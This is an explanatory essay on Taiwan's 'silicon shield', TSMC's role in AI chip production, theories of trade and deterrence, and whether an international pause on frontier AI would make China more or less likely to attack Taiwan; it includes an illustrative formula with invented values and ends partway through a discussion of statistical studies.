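# Taiwan's silicon shield and the security cost of lower demand for AI chips

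## The silicon shield argument and the question a pause raises

The silicon shield is the claim that dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking the island, or would bring other states to Taiwan's defence if China attacked. The argument mainly concerns Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced processors to other firms' designs.

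When the phrase came into use around 2000, the worry was about desktop computers and network equipment, but now it is largely about AI. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI chips could deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security. But if demand for AI chips helps to protect Taiwan, an international agreement to stop or cap the most capable AI systems might leave it less protected, and Taiwan would have a reason to oppose any such agreement.

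### Taiwan's status and the American position

Taiwan has 23.3 million people, an elected government and its own armed forces, yet few states recognise it as a country because of an unfinished civil war. Japan took the island from China's Qing Empire in 1895 and held it until 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of the mainland, took over. In 1949 the Communist Party won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, which has never governed Taiwan. The defeated government withdrew to the island, kept the name Republic of China and ruled under martial law until 1987. Voters first elected a president directly in 1996, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Taiwan* (2026).

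*The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), published by China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, bases China's claim to Taiwan on imperial history, Allied declarations from the Second World War and the UN resolution that gave Beijing China's seat. It calls peaceful unification the "first choice" but says "we will not renounce the use of force", an option it reserves for separatism and outside interference. It also promises that unification would not harm other countries' economic interests in Taiwan, and a foreign government that believed this would have one less reason to go to war over the island.

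Until the end of 1978, the United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China and had a defence treaty with it. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to Beijing, and a year later it let the treaty lapse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, the United States takes no position on who is sovereign over Taiwan. In the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), the U.S. Congress set out what would replace the treaty. The United States would supply Taiwan with defensive arms and maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. Congress also declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be "of grave concern", so the wording covers restrictions on shipping as well as invasion. Congress did not promise to fight. If a threat arises, the President must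 report it, and he and Congress then decide on "appropriate action".

All of this was in place eight years before TSMC was founded, so American interest in Taiwan cannot have begun with chips, though chips may have increased it.

Because the United States has not promised to defend Taiwan, it can maintain strategic ambiguity, its policy of not saying whether it would fight for the island. The policy's defenders hope that doubt will keep Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and his administration then said that policy had not changed. President Trump has gone back to declining to answer. On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that Xi Jinping had asked him the question that day and that he had replied, "I don't talk about that", according to the transcript that Senate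 Democrats published as *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026). He was also holding back a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip" with China.

Jacques deLisle saw "unstrategic ambiguity" in such events in *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in September, the American ambassador to Beijing said that U.S. Taiwan policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

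Nobody in Beijing or Taipei can be sure what an American president would do, and much of the silicon shield argument is a guess about what would influence that decision. Taiwanese officials want chips to be a factor. AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the day after the September summit ended, a senior Taiwanese diplomat said arming Taiwan served the American national interest and cited the island's supply of semiconductors to the world as one reason.

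### How TSMC came to make the chips that AI needs

Until the 1980s, most chip companies both designed and manufactured their chips. A contract chipmaker, or foundry, only manufactures chips that other companies design. Its customers include "fabless" firms such as Nvidia, which design chips but own no factories. Morris Chang, a veteran of the American firm Texas Instruments, founded TSMC on this model in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips. He could draw on engineers from the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a laboratory the government had set up in 1973.

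TSMC sold no chips of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Scale probably mattered more, because a fab (fabrication plant) for the newest chips costs well over ten billion dollars and only a company with many large customers can keep one full. Engineers also learn about defects from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a fab prints its chips, so the fab with the most orders tends to improve fastest. Rivals fell behind, with the American foundry GlobalFoundries stopping work on newer processes in 2018 and Intel releasing its 10-nanometre process years late. (The nanometre figures are now names for generations of manufacturing and do not measure any part of the chip.) Samsung and Intel still compete for outside customers, at much smaller volumes. Chang has offered a simpler explanation, quoted in the online magazine Domino Theory: when a machine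 breaks down at one in the morning, engineers in Taiwan fix it at two, and American engineers fix it the next day.

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, are chips built to train and run AI models. They spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, using thousands of small arithmetic units at once. A newer manufacturing process fits more of these units into the same area and reduces the electricity needed for each operation. The electricity saving matters a lot because a data centre can draw only so much power, so a company that gets more calculations from each watt can run more AI in the same building. Chip designers therefore order the newest process they can get, or the one just behind it. Phone makers often take the first batches of chips made with a new process.

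The size of a single chip is also limited. Lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light, can expose only eight or nine square centimetres at a time, and the largest accelerator chips already nearly fill that area. Manufacturers get around this limit through packaging, the step in which they mount finished chips and wire them together. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets processor chips beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. Without such close connections, the arithmetic units would spend much of their time waiting for data. A firm like Nvidia therefore needs both wafers and packaging from TSMC, and a shortage of either delays the finished product. It also depends on South Korea, where most of the memory is made, and the Netherlands, which supplies the most advanced lithography machines.

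TSMC has begun to build fabs abroad, but its production is still centred on Taiwan's west coast, which faces China. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the fabs there are about 130 kilometres from China at the nearest point, and most are close to beaches where military planners think an invasion force might land. TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu and the fabs around it are 12 kilometres from the sea. A war could stop production even if both sides wanted to spare the factories.

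### From a newspaper article to a president's essay

Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher who appears in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *'Silicon Shield'* podcast, credits the term to Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited a magazine on Asia's electronics business. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, an opinion article for the International Herald Tribune, Addison (2000) noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that an attack would cut off a large part of that supply, take trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies and do potentially lethal damage to IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, which relied on Taiwanese factories. He therefore considered American military action to protect the island "highly probable". Addison compared the situation to the Gulf War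 of 1991, in which he believed the American-led coalition had cared more about Kuwait's oil than about its freedom.

He also saw that a deterrent works only on someone who knows about it. He wrote that Chinese officers might not realise what the loss of one Taiwanese chip plant would do to the world's computer makers, but that President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former electronics minister, must know.

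Eight months later, Addison wrote in the Taipei Times (2001) that more than 300 American fabless firms bought over half of their wafers from Taiwanese foundries, and that Dell had bought $4.5 billion worth of computer parts from Taiwan in a year. Michael Dell and Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, both supported President George W. Bush, and Addison expected them to press him to protect their suppliers. The first article had not explained how a commercial loss would lead to a military decision. Addison also now called American intervention "certain" rather than highly probable. A documentary followed, and according to a review in the Taipei Times (2009), it argued that the computer chip had guaranteed Taiwan's survival.

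In a Foreign Affairs essay, *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry a "silicon shield" with which Taiwan could protect "itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains (Tsai, 2021). Her claim is milder than Addison's, because she did not write that anyone would go to war over chips. The phrase appears in one sentence of a long essay, and her explanation of why the fall of Taiwan would be a catastrophe is about democracy, alliances and the line of islands from Japan to Borneo. The Taipei Times reported that around the same time a Taiwanese ministry played down the label, telling reporters it was "more appropriate" to say that Taiwan had an important position in the global supply chain.

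Domino Theory distinguishes two current meanings of "silicon shield". In the first, China refrains from attacking Taiwan because a war would cut off chips that China itself needs. In the second, China refrains because other states might fight to save their own chip supply. A state that might defend Taiwan is a protector, and the most important protector is the United States.

The version about China's own supply requires that China buy chips from Taiwan that it cannot replace, and that its leaders mind losing them more than they want unification. It does not require any protector to act. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, told Domino Theory in 2024 that this version came from Addison, but Addison's 2000 article does not mention China's need for chips. *Taiwan's Economic Clout May Be Its Shield*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May 2000, came closer. It reported that many people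 in Taipei thought China's growing economic ties to the island had made a war much less likely. Most of the experts Domino Theory interviewed considered this version out of date, since American export controls already keep many of TSMC's best chips from China and Beijing would rather make its own. Chien-Huei Wu, of the research institute Academia Sinica, went further, saying that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride, "not for TSMC".

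The version about protectors depends on more conditions. A protector must value the chips enough to risk war with a nuclear power, Chinese leaders must believe that it does, and fighting must be a plausible way to keep the chips coming. Addison's comparison with Kuwait is weakest on the last condition, because an oilfield can burn and still hold oil a year later, while a wrecked fab is worth very little. The magazine's experts disagreed about this version. Wu thought the American interest in Taiwan lay in global leadership and the security of Japan, an American ally. Kristy Hsu, who studies Taiwan's ties with South-East Asia, said most people in Taiwan attribute the recent growth in American, Japanese and European support to chips.

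The two versions of the argument depend on different customers, which matters for AI policy. American companies buy most of the AI accelerators that TSMC makes, and export controls limit what China can buy. A fall in demand for accelerators would therefore affect the protectors' reasons to fight much more than China's fear of losing its own chip supply.

### What a pause would stop, and how it might reach Taiwan

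A frontier AI pause is an international agreement to stop or cap the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists. Trump told reporters on that flight from Beijing that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, and guardrails could be much weaker than a pause.

The mildest form of pause is a cap on training, the long computation that produces a model. Governments would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model. Companies could still run the models they already had for as many customers as they liked, and could keep buying accelerators to do it.

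Governments could instead freeze the total capacity of the world's AI data centres, whatever their owners used it for. Depending on the terms, owners might still replace old chips, and orders would shrink to those replacements. Orders would fall further if the limit applied to computing power rather than the number of chips, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones.

A halt to making AI accelerators goes furthest, since TSMC would lose those orders entirely. Its fabs could use the same processes to make chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, but those customers might not want all the spare capacity. How long any of these rules lasts also matters, because a fab takes years to build and a company that expects a six-month pause will plan differently from one that expects a ten-year pause.

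The argument that a pause would endanger Taiwan, and that Taiwan would resist it, has four links:

1. A pause cuts demand for chips made in Taiwan.
2. Lower demand cuts other countries' dependence on Taiwan.
3. Lower dependence weakens the deterrence of China.
4. Taiwan therefore resists a pause.

Each link can fail separately. A cap on training would let companies keep buying accelerators to run existing models, so demand might hardly fall. Even if demand did fall, dependence might not fall much, because dependence is the loss a country would suffer if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, after it had found what substitutes it could. A country could buy half as many chips and still have nowhere else to get them. It would also still need the chips in its phones, cars and weapons, which a pause on AI would not affect.

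Deterrence may come from something other than chips, such as the American navy or the difficulty of landing an army across 130 kilometres of water. The chip industry could even weaken deterrence if it is part of what makes Taiwan worth attacking. The effect of a pause also shrinks with each step of the argument that holds only partly. If a pause removed half of the demand but only a twentieth of the dependence, Beijing would have little new to consider, even if deterrence followed dependence exactly.

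The last link is what Taiwan's government would do, which depends on what its ministers believe and want. They might defend the shield without good evidence that it works. They might oppose a pause simply because of the income it would cost. "Making money is the most important thing in Taiwan," Shih-Chang Hung, a professor of technology management at National Tsing Hua University, told Domino Theory, since prosperity has to make up for political isolation. They might also accept a pause that weakened the shield, because they feared uncontrolled AI more or because the United States offered something better in return, such as an explicit promise to fight for Taiwan.

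## What theories of trade and deterrence predict

Whether lower dependence would weaken deterrence is one case of an older question about whether countries that trade with each other are less likely to fight. Political scientists have given opposite answers, and *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in International Security, found considerable evidence for both. The silicon shield argument relies on parts of both answers.

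### Trade as a cost of war and as a reason for war

Liberal theory holds that trade discourages war because both countries gain from trading and would lose those gains by fighting. *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland 1996) traces the idea to Richard Cobden, the British free-trade campaigner of the 1850s, and to Norman Angell, who argued just before the First World War and again in 1933 that war between modern economies was "commercially suicidal". Angell thought leaders might still start such wars because they did not understand how little a modern state could gain by force. The theory predicts that the country that depends more on the trade is less likely to attack, because it has more to lose.

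Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states from one another, draw the opposite conclusion. Imports can stop in a crisis. Oil may be a small part of a country's import bill, but the economy could still collapse without it, so the country's leaders have a reason to seize the source. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that states try to "control what they depend on". In this theory, the more dependent country is more likely to attack.

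The version of the silicon shield in which Beijing holds back because it would lose chips it needs is a liberal argument. Liberal theory gives much less support to the version in which protectors such as the United States would defend Taiwan to secure their own chip supply. The United States would also lose trade by fighting, so if trade restrains the countries that depend on it, the theory predicts that Washington would stay out, at least if Beijing offers to keep the chips coming. Going to war over chips would fit realist theory better, because realists expect states to use force to hold on to something they cannot do without. Anyone who believes both versions has to explain why dependence on the same factories would deter China from fighting but lead the United States to fight.

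### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Copeland's own theory offers an explanation. He argued that leaders base their decisions on the trade they expect in future, whereas liberals and realists had both looked at current levels of trade.

In Copeland's example, a country has an economy of 100 units if it trades with nobody and 110 if it trades freely with a partner. To reach 110 it has to specialise, which means it stops making some goods and builds factories that run on imported materials. If the partner then cuts it off, the economy falls to 85. Copeland measures the country's dependence as 25 units, the 10 it gains from trade plus the 15 it would fall below self-sufficiency if trade stopped. The figure is smaller for a country that could turn to other suppliers.

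The trade is worth 10 units to the country's leaders if they are certain it will continue, and minus 15 if they are certain it will be cut off. In between, its expected value is an average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. With these numbers, it reaches zero when they put the chance of continued trade at 60 per cent. Below that, they expect to lose from peace, and may choose a war they expect to be very damaging as the lesser evil. High dependence therefore keeps the peace only while a state expects continued access. Copeland developed the theory partly to explain why Germany went to war in 1914 at a time of very high trade.

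On this account, China and the United States could react differently to the same dependence on Taiwan's chips. China would hold back as long as it expected to keep receiving chips in peacetime, while a Chinese attack would end the American expectation of access and so give Washington a reason to fight. But if Washington believed Beijing's promise not to harm other countries' economic interests in Taiwan, it would still expect to receive chips after a Chinese takeover and would have no chip-related reason to resist one.

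Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied the theory to Taiwan. He wrote that China's hope of catching up with the United States rested on chips below seven nanometres, the newest generations, which only Taiwan could mass-produce at high quality. He compared this dependence to Japan's reliance on American- and British-controlled oil before the 1941 embargo, and advised Washington to assure Beijing that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the machines for making them. Two months later the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that TSMC makes. *A Discussion on Geopolitical Risk of Taiwan Semiconductor Industry* (2023) concludes that further restrictions of this kind could end in armed conflict.

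China has not attacked since, but this does not refute Copeland, because his theory does not specify how far expectations must fall before a state prefers war. The lack of a threshold also makes the theory a weaker guide to policy. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist who studies trade and conflict, has objected that the theory is less new than it seems. A state that attacks cannot lose the trade it has already had, so arguments about losing trade were always about the future. His objection seems right, but it does not address the 15 units in Copeland's example, which represent the harm that makes a cut-off worse than never having traded.

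The effect of an AI pause would depend largely on whom it restricted. A pause that held back American and Chinese companies alike would reduce China's chip purchases without giving Beijing reason to think that Washington meant to keep China down, but one that left export controls in place and froze an American lead might be, in Copeland's terms, about the worst signal Washington could send.

### What a conqueror could take

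If Taiwan's chip industry is valuable enough to protect the island, it may also give an attacker a reason to seize it. The strength of this prize motive depends on how much of the industry's value would survive capture.

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in 1996 that conquering an industrial country could still pay if the occupier was ruthless enough to suppress resistance, as Nazi Germany was in Western Europe. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, replied that a conqueror would now gain much less even from a population that did not resist. He considered only the gains from the captured economy, not the cost of the fighting or any sanctions.

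One of his reasons was that companies had spread their production across many countries. In the past, an army that captured a country's car industry got everything it needed to build cars. Now it might get only a transmission factory, while the engines and body panels are made in other countries, and it would have to buy the missing parts, make them or conquer more countries. A fab is an extreme case. China might capture the machines already installed at Hsinchu, but it would still need American chip designs, Dutch spare parts and South Korean memory to keep making AI accelerators.

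Brooks's other main reason was that rich economies depend on what people know. Some of the most skilled workers may escape, and machines lose much of their value without the people who know how to run them. Investors will not risk money where an occupier might confiscate the proceeds. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or avoiding work, and watching everybody closely will probably reduce innovation. TSMC's lead comes from thousands of small improvements by engineers who want the process to work, so it could fade quickly under occupation.

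Brooks noted that the value of a captured link in a supply chain depends on how important the link is and how many other suppliers exist. He thought that most companies in 1999 had plenty of alternatives. Taiwan is an exception because buyers of the newest chips have few, so a conqueror who kept TSMC running could charge them a great deal or decide which of them to serve. Keeping it running would be hard, though, because the foreign companies that supply and service the machines could leave. On balance, Brooks's reasoning implies that the conqueror would gain little, and less over time as the machines wore out and rivals advanced. In a later book, *The Political Economy of Security*, Brooks examines sixteen ways in which economic factors affect conflict and concludes that globalised manufacturing sometimes promotes peace and sometimes undermines it.

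### Chokepoints and the reason to cut a rival off

China might also attack to cut a rival off from Taiwan's chips, even if it did not expect to use the fabs itself. Destroying the fabs would serve this denial motive as well as capturing them would.

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that large networks usually grow unevenly, whereas liberals had tended to assume that more trade would make countries about equally vulnerable to each other. A few hubs emerge that everyone else has to go through. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a "bargaining advantage" that comes from a position in a network.

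A government's control over a network depends on its laws and institutions as well as on having the hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman compared the messaging system that banks use for international payments with the internet. In banking, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off. On the internet, American agencies could obtain data from the big companies, but the government lacked the domestic legal means to cut other states off.

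Several governments each have part of this control over chips. Taiwan has jurisdiction over the fabs. The United States has leverage over them through American chipmaking tools and design software, and the Dutch government has leverage through lithography machines. The United States uses its leverage to enforce export controls that keep many of the best chips from Chinese buyers, so Beijing may see the fabs less as a supplier that China depends on than as a chokepoint that the United States controls.

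A war that stopped the fabs would hurt American AI companies far more than their Chinese competitors. Export controls and rising American demand for AI both widen that gap. A pause could benefit Taiwan because if American companies needed fewer new accelerators, China would gain less by cutting them off.

The denial motive may still be weaker than this suggests, since China can hurt American industry without going to war. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic and military products need, and can restrict their export. *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States is now a target of such pressure itself.

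### Fighting now for fear of being weaker later

A state that expects to fall behind a rival may start a war it would otherwise avoid, which political scientists call a preventive war. Even if the state is content with the present balance of power, the rival cannot convincingly promise not to exploit a future advantage, so fighting now may look better than bargaining from weakness later. Copeland's theory is partly a theory of preventive war, since a state that expects to lose vital imports also expects to decline.

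Dependence can feed the same fear even when nobody has cut anything off. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024), in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*, built a mathematical model in which one state can grow more dependent on another over time. They found that the leverage this gives the other state in political disputes can create incentives for war. A government that expects its growing dependence to force repeated concessions may prefer to fight while it still can.

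Preventive war logic applies to Taiwan only if Chinese leaders believe that waiting will weaken their position. They might believe this if they thought American companies were gaining a permanent lead in AI. But if they expect China's chipmakers to catch up and its armed forces to keep gaining on America's, waiting is the better plan. The theory does not establish which of these they believe.

### One calculation for all the motives

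A simple formula shows how these theories fit together. Let China's net gain from attacking Taiwan, compared with leaving things as they are, be

**p(V + S) + D − M − qW − L**

The values below are invented. They show how the formula works and are not estimates of anything.

| Term | Meaning | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V | Political value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan | 100 | 100 |
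| S | Value of the captured chip industry | 5 | 2 |
| D | Value of cutting a rival off from Taiwan's chips | 15 | 2 |
| M | Military cost | 40 | 40 |
| q | Chance that a protector fights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | Added cost to China if a protector fights | 80 | 80 |
| L | China's own economic loss | 10 | 7 |
| | **Net gain from attack** | **−22.5** | **−34** |

China gets V and S only if it wins, so p multiplies both. It may get D even if it loses, because a failed invasion can still stop the fabs. The term qW reflects the rule, described by the think tank Defense Priorities, that deterrence combines the severity of a punishment with its credibility, so even a terrible punishment deters very little if nobody expects it.

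Without a pause, China's net gain from attacking is 0.5 × 105 + 15 − 40 − 40 − 10 = −22.5, so it does better by not attacking. The pause in the last column lowers all three chip terms. The captured industry would be worth less and rivals would lose less from a cut-off, and both changes discourage an attack. China would also have fewer chips to lose, which encourages one. Overall, the net gain falls to −34, so an attack becomes less attractive.

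That result assumes the pause doesn't change q, the chance of intervention. According to the silicon shield argument, the pause would lower q, because if protectors care about Taiwan partly for its chips, they become less likely to fight as they need the chips less. With the pause in place, the net gain is 6 − 80q, which equals the original −22.5 when q is about 0.36. If the pause lowered q from 0.5 to below 0.36, Taiwan would be less safe than before, but if q fell only to 0.4, Taiwan would still be safer.

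Deterrence can weaken without giving an attacker a net gain. Before the pause, an attack yields a net gain only if q is below about 0.22. With the pause, q must be below 0.075, because there is less to win.

More generally, a pause weakens deterrence when W times the fall in q plus the fall in L is greater than p times the fall in S plus the fall in D. In the example, almost all of the pause's benefit comes from D, which drops by 13. Someone who thinks the denial motive was never important might start D at 3 instead of 15. The pause then makes an attack very slightly more attractive even if q does not change (−34 with the pause, −34.5 without). So whether someone thinks a pause would endanger Taiwan can depend heavily on whether they think Beijing would fight to deprive Americans of chips.

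The chip terms are also small compared with the others. Raising China's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 10.5 to the net gain, nearly as much as the pause subtracts. This follows from the large V in the invented numbers, but most people who study Taiwan would probably agree that Beijing values the island far more than its factories.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats p and q as independent, although a protector that fights also makes a Chinese victory less likely. Suppose China would win 70 per cent of the time if nobody intervened and 30 per cent of the time if a protector did. At q = 0.5 the chance of success is still 0.5, but it now rises as q falls, so the break-even value of q moves from 0.36 to about 0.40. A smaller loss of American interest would then cancel the benefit of the pause.

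China also has options besides attacking or doing nothing, such as a quarantine. Its coastguard and customs officers would take control of Taiwan's sea and air traffic by inspecting it, without declaring a blockade. China would lose less than in an invasion, and Taiwan's protectors might be slower to fight. A quarantine would also leave the fabs standing and let Beijing decide which shipments left the island, giving it the chokepoint effect without a conquest. A threat that deters an invasion may not deter a quarantine, and a change in dependence could affect the risk of each differently.

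Finally, the formula sets the value of not attacking at zero. A government that expected steady decline in peacetime, as in Copeland's theory, might value peace at −30 and prefer a war worth −22.5. All the values are also beliefs of a few people in Beijing, who may be wrong, and the formula leaves out the possibility that they would attack whatever the consequences.

### The proposal to disable the fabs

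In *Broken Nest*, an article in the journal of the US Army War College, the American scholars McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed deliberately changing China's calculation. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and thought the Americans and Japanese would need 24 to respond. If so, threatening to defeat an invasion (called deterrence by denial, which is unrelated to the denial motive) would work less and less well. They preferred deterrence by punishment, which accepts that the attacker may win but ensures that it would regret invading.

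McKinney and Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They cited Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that Germany relied on. If Taiwan carried out the threat, China would lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a major war, and the shortage would last for years after the fighting ended.

Taiwan gains by making a threat like this before an invasion, but the threat is hard to make credible. Carrying it out after a successful invasion would ruin what remains of Taiwan's economy and save nothing, and Chinese planners can see that in advance. McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. Such a mechanism would remove the temptation to back down, but it could be triggered by accident.

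They did not expect the fabs alone to deter Beijing. The package also included sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons, though they admitted that none of the punishments would be enough by itself. In return, Washington would state plainly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, to lower what they call the cost of restraint, meaning how much Beijing loses by tolerating the present situation.

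Critics raised several objections to destroying TSMC's fabs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks argued that the fate of the fabs would not change Beijing's mind, because China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if it were poor and agricultural. Talk of destroying the fabs also helped Chinese propaganda. By early 2023 China's foreign minister was asking why the United States was secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Sacks also thought demolition was unnecessary because the fabs could not keep running without American and allied machinery, which governments could withhold. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* added that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles and recommended a chip embargo instead.

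McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, answers each of these objections. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years, since before the chip industry existed, but has not invaded because the costs seemed higher than the benefits. Anything that changes the expected costs or benefits can therefore matter, even if it is not the main reason China wants the island. This seems a fair reply to the claim that chips are irrelevant, but it does not show that they matter much, and McKinney claims only an improvement "on the margin".

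McKinney was less convinced that foreign suppliers could make the fabs useless by staying away. Chinese engineers had already done better with older lithography machines than many people expected, and given time they might get the captured equipment working well enough. Telling Beijing that the factories would be worthless without outside help could then encourage it to try. Sacks's argument is strong for the first years after a conquest, when spare parts and new machines would stop arriving, but McKinney's gets stronger the further ahead Chinese planners look.

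Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, had objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that her objection seemed to assume the United States would go on buying chips from occupied Taiwan. Whether or not she meant that, the possibility is the weak point in the protector version of the silicon shield, because a country that badly needs the chips has a reason to fight for Taiwan but also a reason to come to terms with whoever ends up running the fabs.

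By the time McKinney replied, a milder form of his idea had appeared. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the newest chips, could disable those machines remotely. According to McKinney, the Dutch government had held exercises on doing so, and Taiwan's technology minister had hinted that the method could work on the machines there. A remote shut-off destroys no buildings and is less likely to be triggered by accident. McKinney also thought it more believable because it involved a foreign company and government. They may find the decision easier because they would not have to live with the ruin of Taiwan's economy. However, the shut-off signal might not reach the machines, since China would probably try to cut Taiwan's communications before or during an invasion.

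A credible threat to disable the fabs mainly removes the prize. In the invented example, reducing S from 5 to zero lowers the net gain from −22.5 to −25. The threat may also raise L a little, though a war would probably stop the fabs anyway. It does not weaken the denial motive. If China wanted to cut American companies off from their chips, it could even welcome the threat, since Taiwan or the Dutch would disable the fabs for it. The threat could also discourage protectors, because fighting cannot save factories that will stop as soon as an invasion begins. With W at 80, a fall in q of just over three percentage points would cancel the benefit of removing the prize.

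McKinney's last argument was that export controls weaken a threat that might deter an attack. The fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it would lose if a war cut off the rest. And if China's efforts to replace the chips fail, seizing Taiwan's factories may look like the only way to keep up. Copeland warned about export controls for a different reason, the loss of hope for future access. A pause would also reduce what China stands to lose, but if it bound American companies too, China would have less catching up to do.

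## Evidence from past crises and wars

Researchers can't observe how much weight Chinese leaders would give to chips when deciding whether to attack Taiwan, but they can check whether governments in past disputes held back when fighting would have meant losing valuable trade.

### Supply chains that an invader cannot capture

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Phuong Pham of the University of Rochester and Melle Scholten of the University of Twente compared how well war is deterred by ordinary trade and by trade in global value chains, where companies in several countries each make part of a product. They expected value chains to deter war better, because an invader can capture an oilfield but not the foreign suppliers that a factory relies on.

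They used qualitative comparative analysis. For each case, the researcher records whether certain conditions were present, such as heavy trade between the two countries, and whether the outcome occurred. The researcher then groups cases that share a combination of conditions and checks which combinations regularly go with the outcome. This method is better than a standard regression, which estimates the average effect of each condition separately, at detecting a condition that matters only alongside others. For example, supply chains might restrain two equally strong countries but not a strong country facing a weak one.

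Pham and Scholten applied the method to all international crises and looked at which ones escalated. They concluded that value chains generally promote peace, and that countries that bring production home may unintentionally make peace less secure.

This result gives the silicon shield argument limited support. The study leaves out disputes that never became crises, and if chips protect Taiwan, they probably do so mostly by keeping disputes from reaching that point. Companies also prefer to build supply chains where they expect peace, so good relations could explain both the trade and the lack of escalation. Finally, the method identifies combinations of conditions but doesn't estimate how much a given fall in trade would raise the risk of war, which is what someone worried about a pause would most want to know.

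In *The Chain of Peace*, an article for War on the Rocks, Pham and Scholten (2026) apply their conclusion to Taiwan and say they think the usual account of the silicon shield gives TSMC too much credit. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a good reason to invade, because seizing the fabs would bring it to the technological frontier in one step. But TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines, which need light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. It also needs specialty chemicals from Japan, and its customers design their chips with mostly American software. Pham and Scholten call this network the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. No supplier is enough by itself, and the loss of any one would stop production.

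This is close to Brooks's point that conquering one link in a supply chain gains little, and it is a good argument against the prize motive. It is a much weaker argument against the denial motive, which does not depend on running the fabs. Fear of losing its Western suppliers altogether could also deter China, though Pham and Scholten accept that this fear weakens as China becomes more self-sufficient. They cite estimates that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030. They also admit that someone who thinks war is most likely in the next few years might reasonably prefer a technological lead to long-term interdependence.

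Pham and Scholten think deterrence depends on what countries trade and whether anyone else can supply it, and that the amount traded matters little. On their account, a pause that only reduced orders for AI accelerators would barely weaken deterrence, which counts against the claim that a pause would endanger Taiwan.

### The statistical record

Statistical studies cover many more cases. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) examined pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. They asked why countries fight at all, since war usually does the two sides more harm than good and some peaceful settlement should suit both better. They argue that each leader knows more than the other about how badly a war would hurt his own country, and has a reason to understate the harm because a country that seems willing to fight gets better terms. If both leaders bluff too much, the talks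 fail.

Trade between two countries should reduce the risk of war between them, because the more they would lose by fighting, the more room there is for a deal. Trade with other countries should increase that risk, because a country with many suppliers loses less by fighting one of them.

Martin and his co-authors tested this on a record of disputes that ranged from displays of force to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they put the average chance of such a conflict in 2000 at 4.46 per cent. They then calculated what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

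| Trade returned to its 1970 level | Chance of conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| None (actual trade) | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world | 3.41% |
| Both | 3.67% |

Three decades of globalisation therefore raised the risk between neighbours by about a fifth. For countries further apart, the effect was much smaller.

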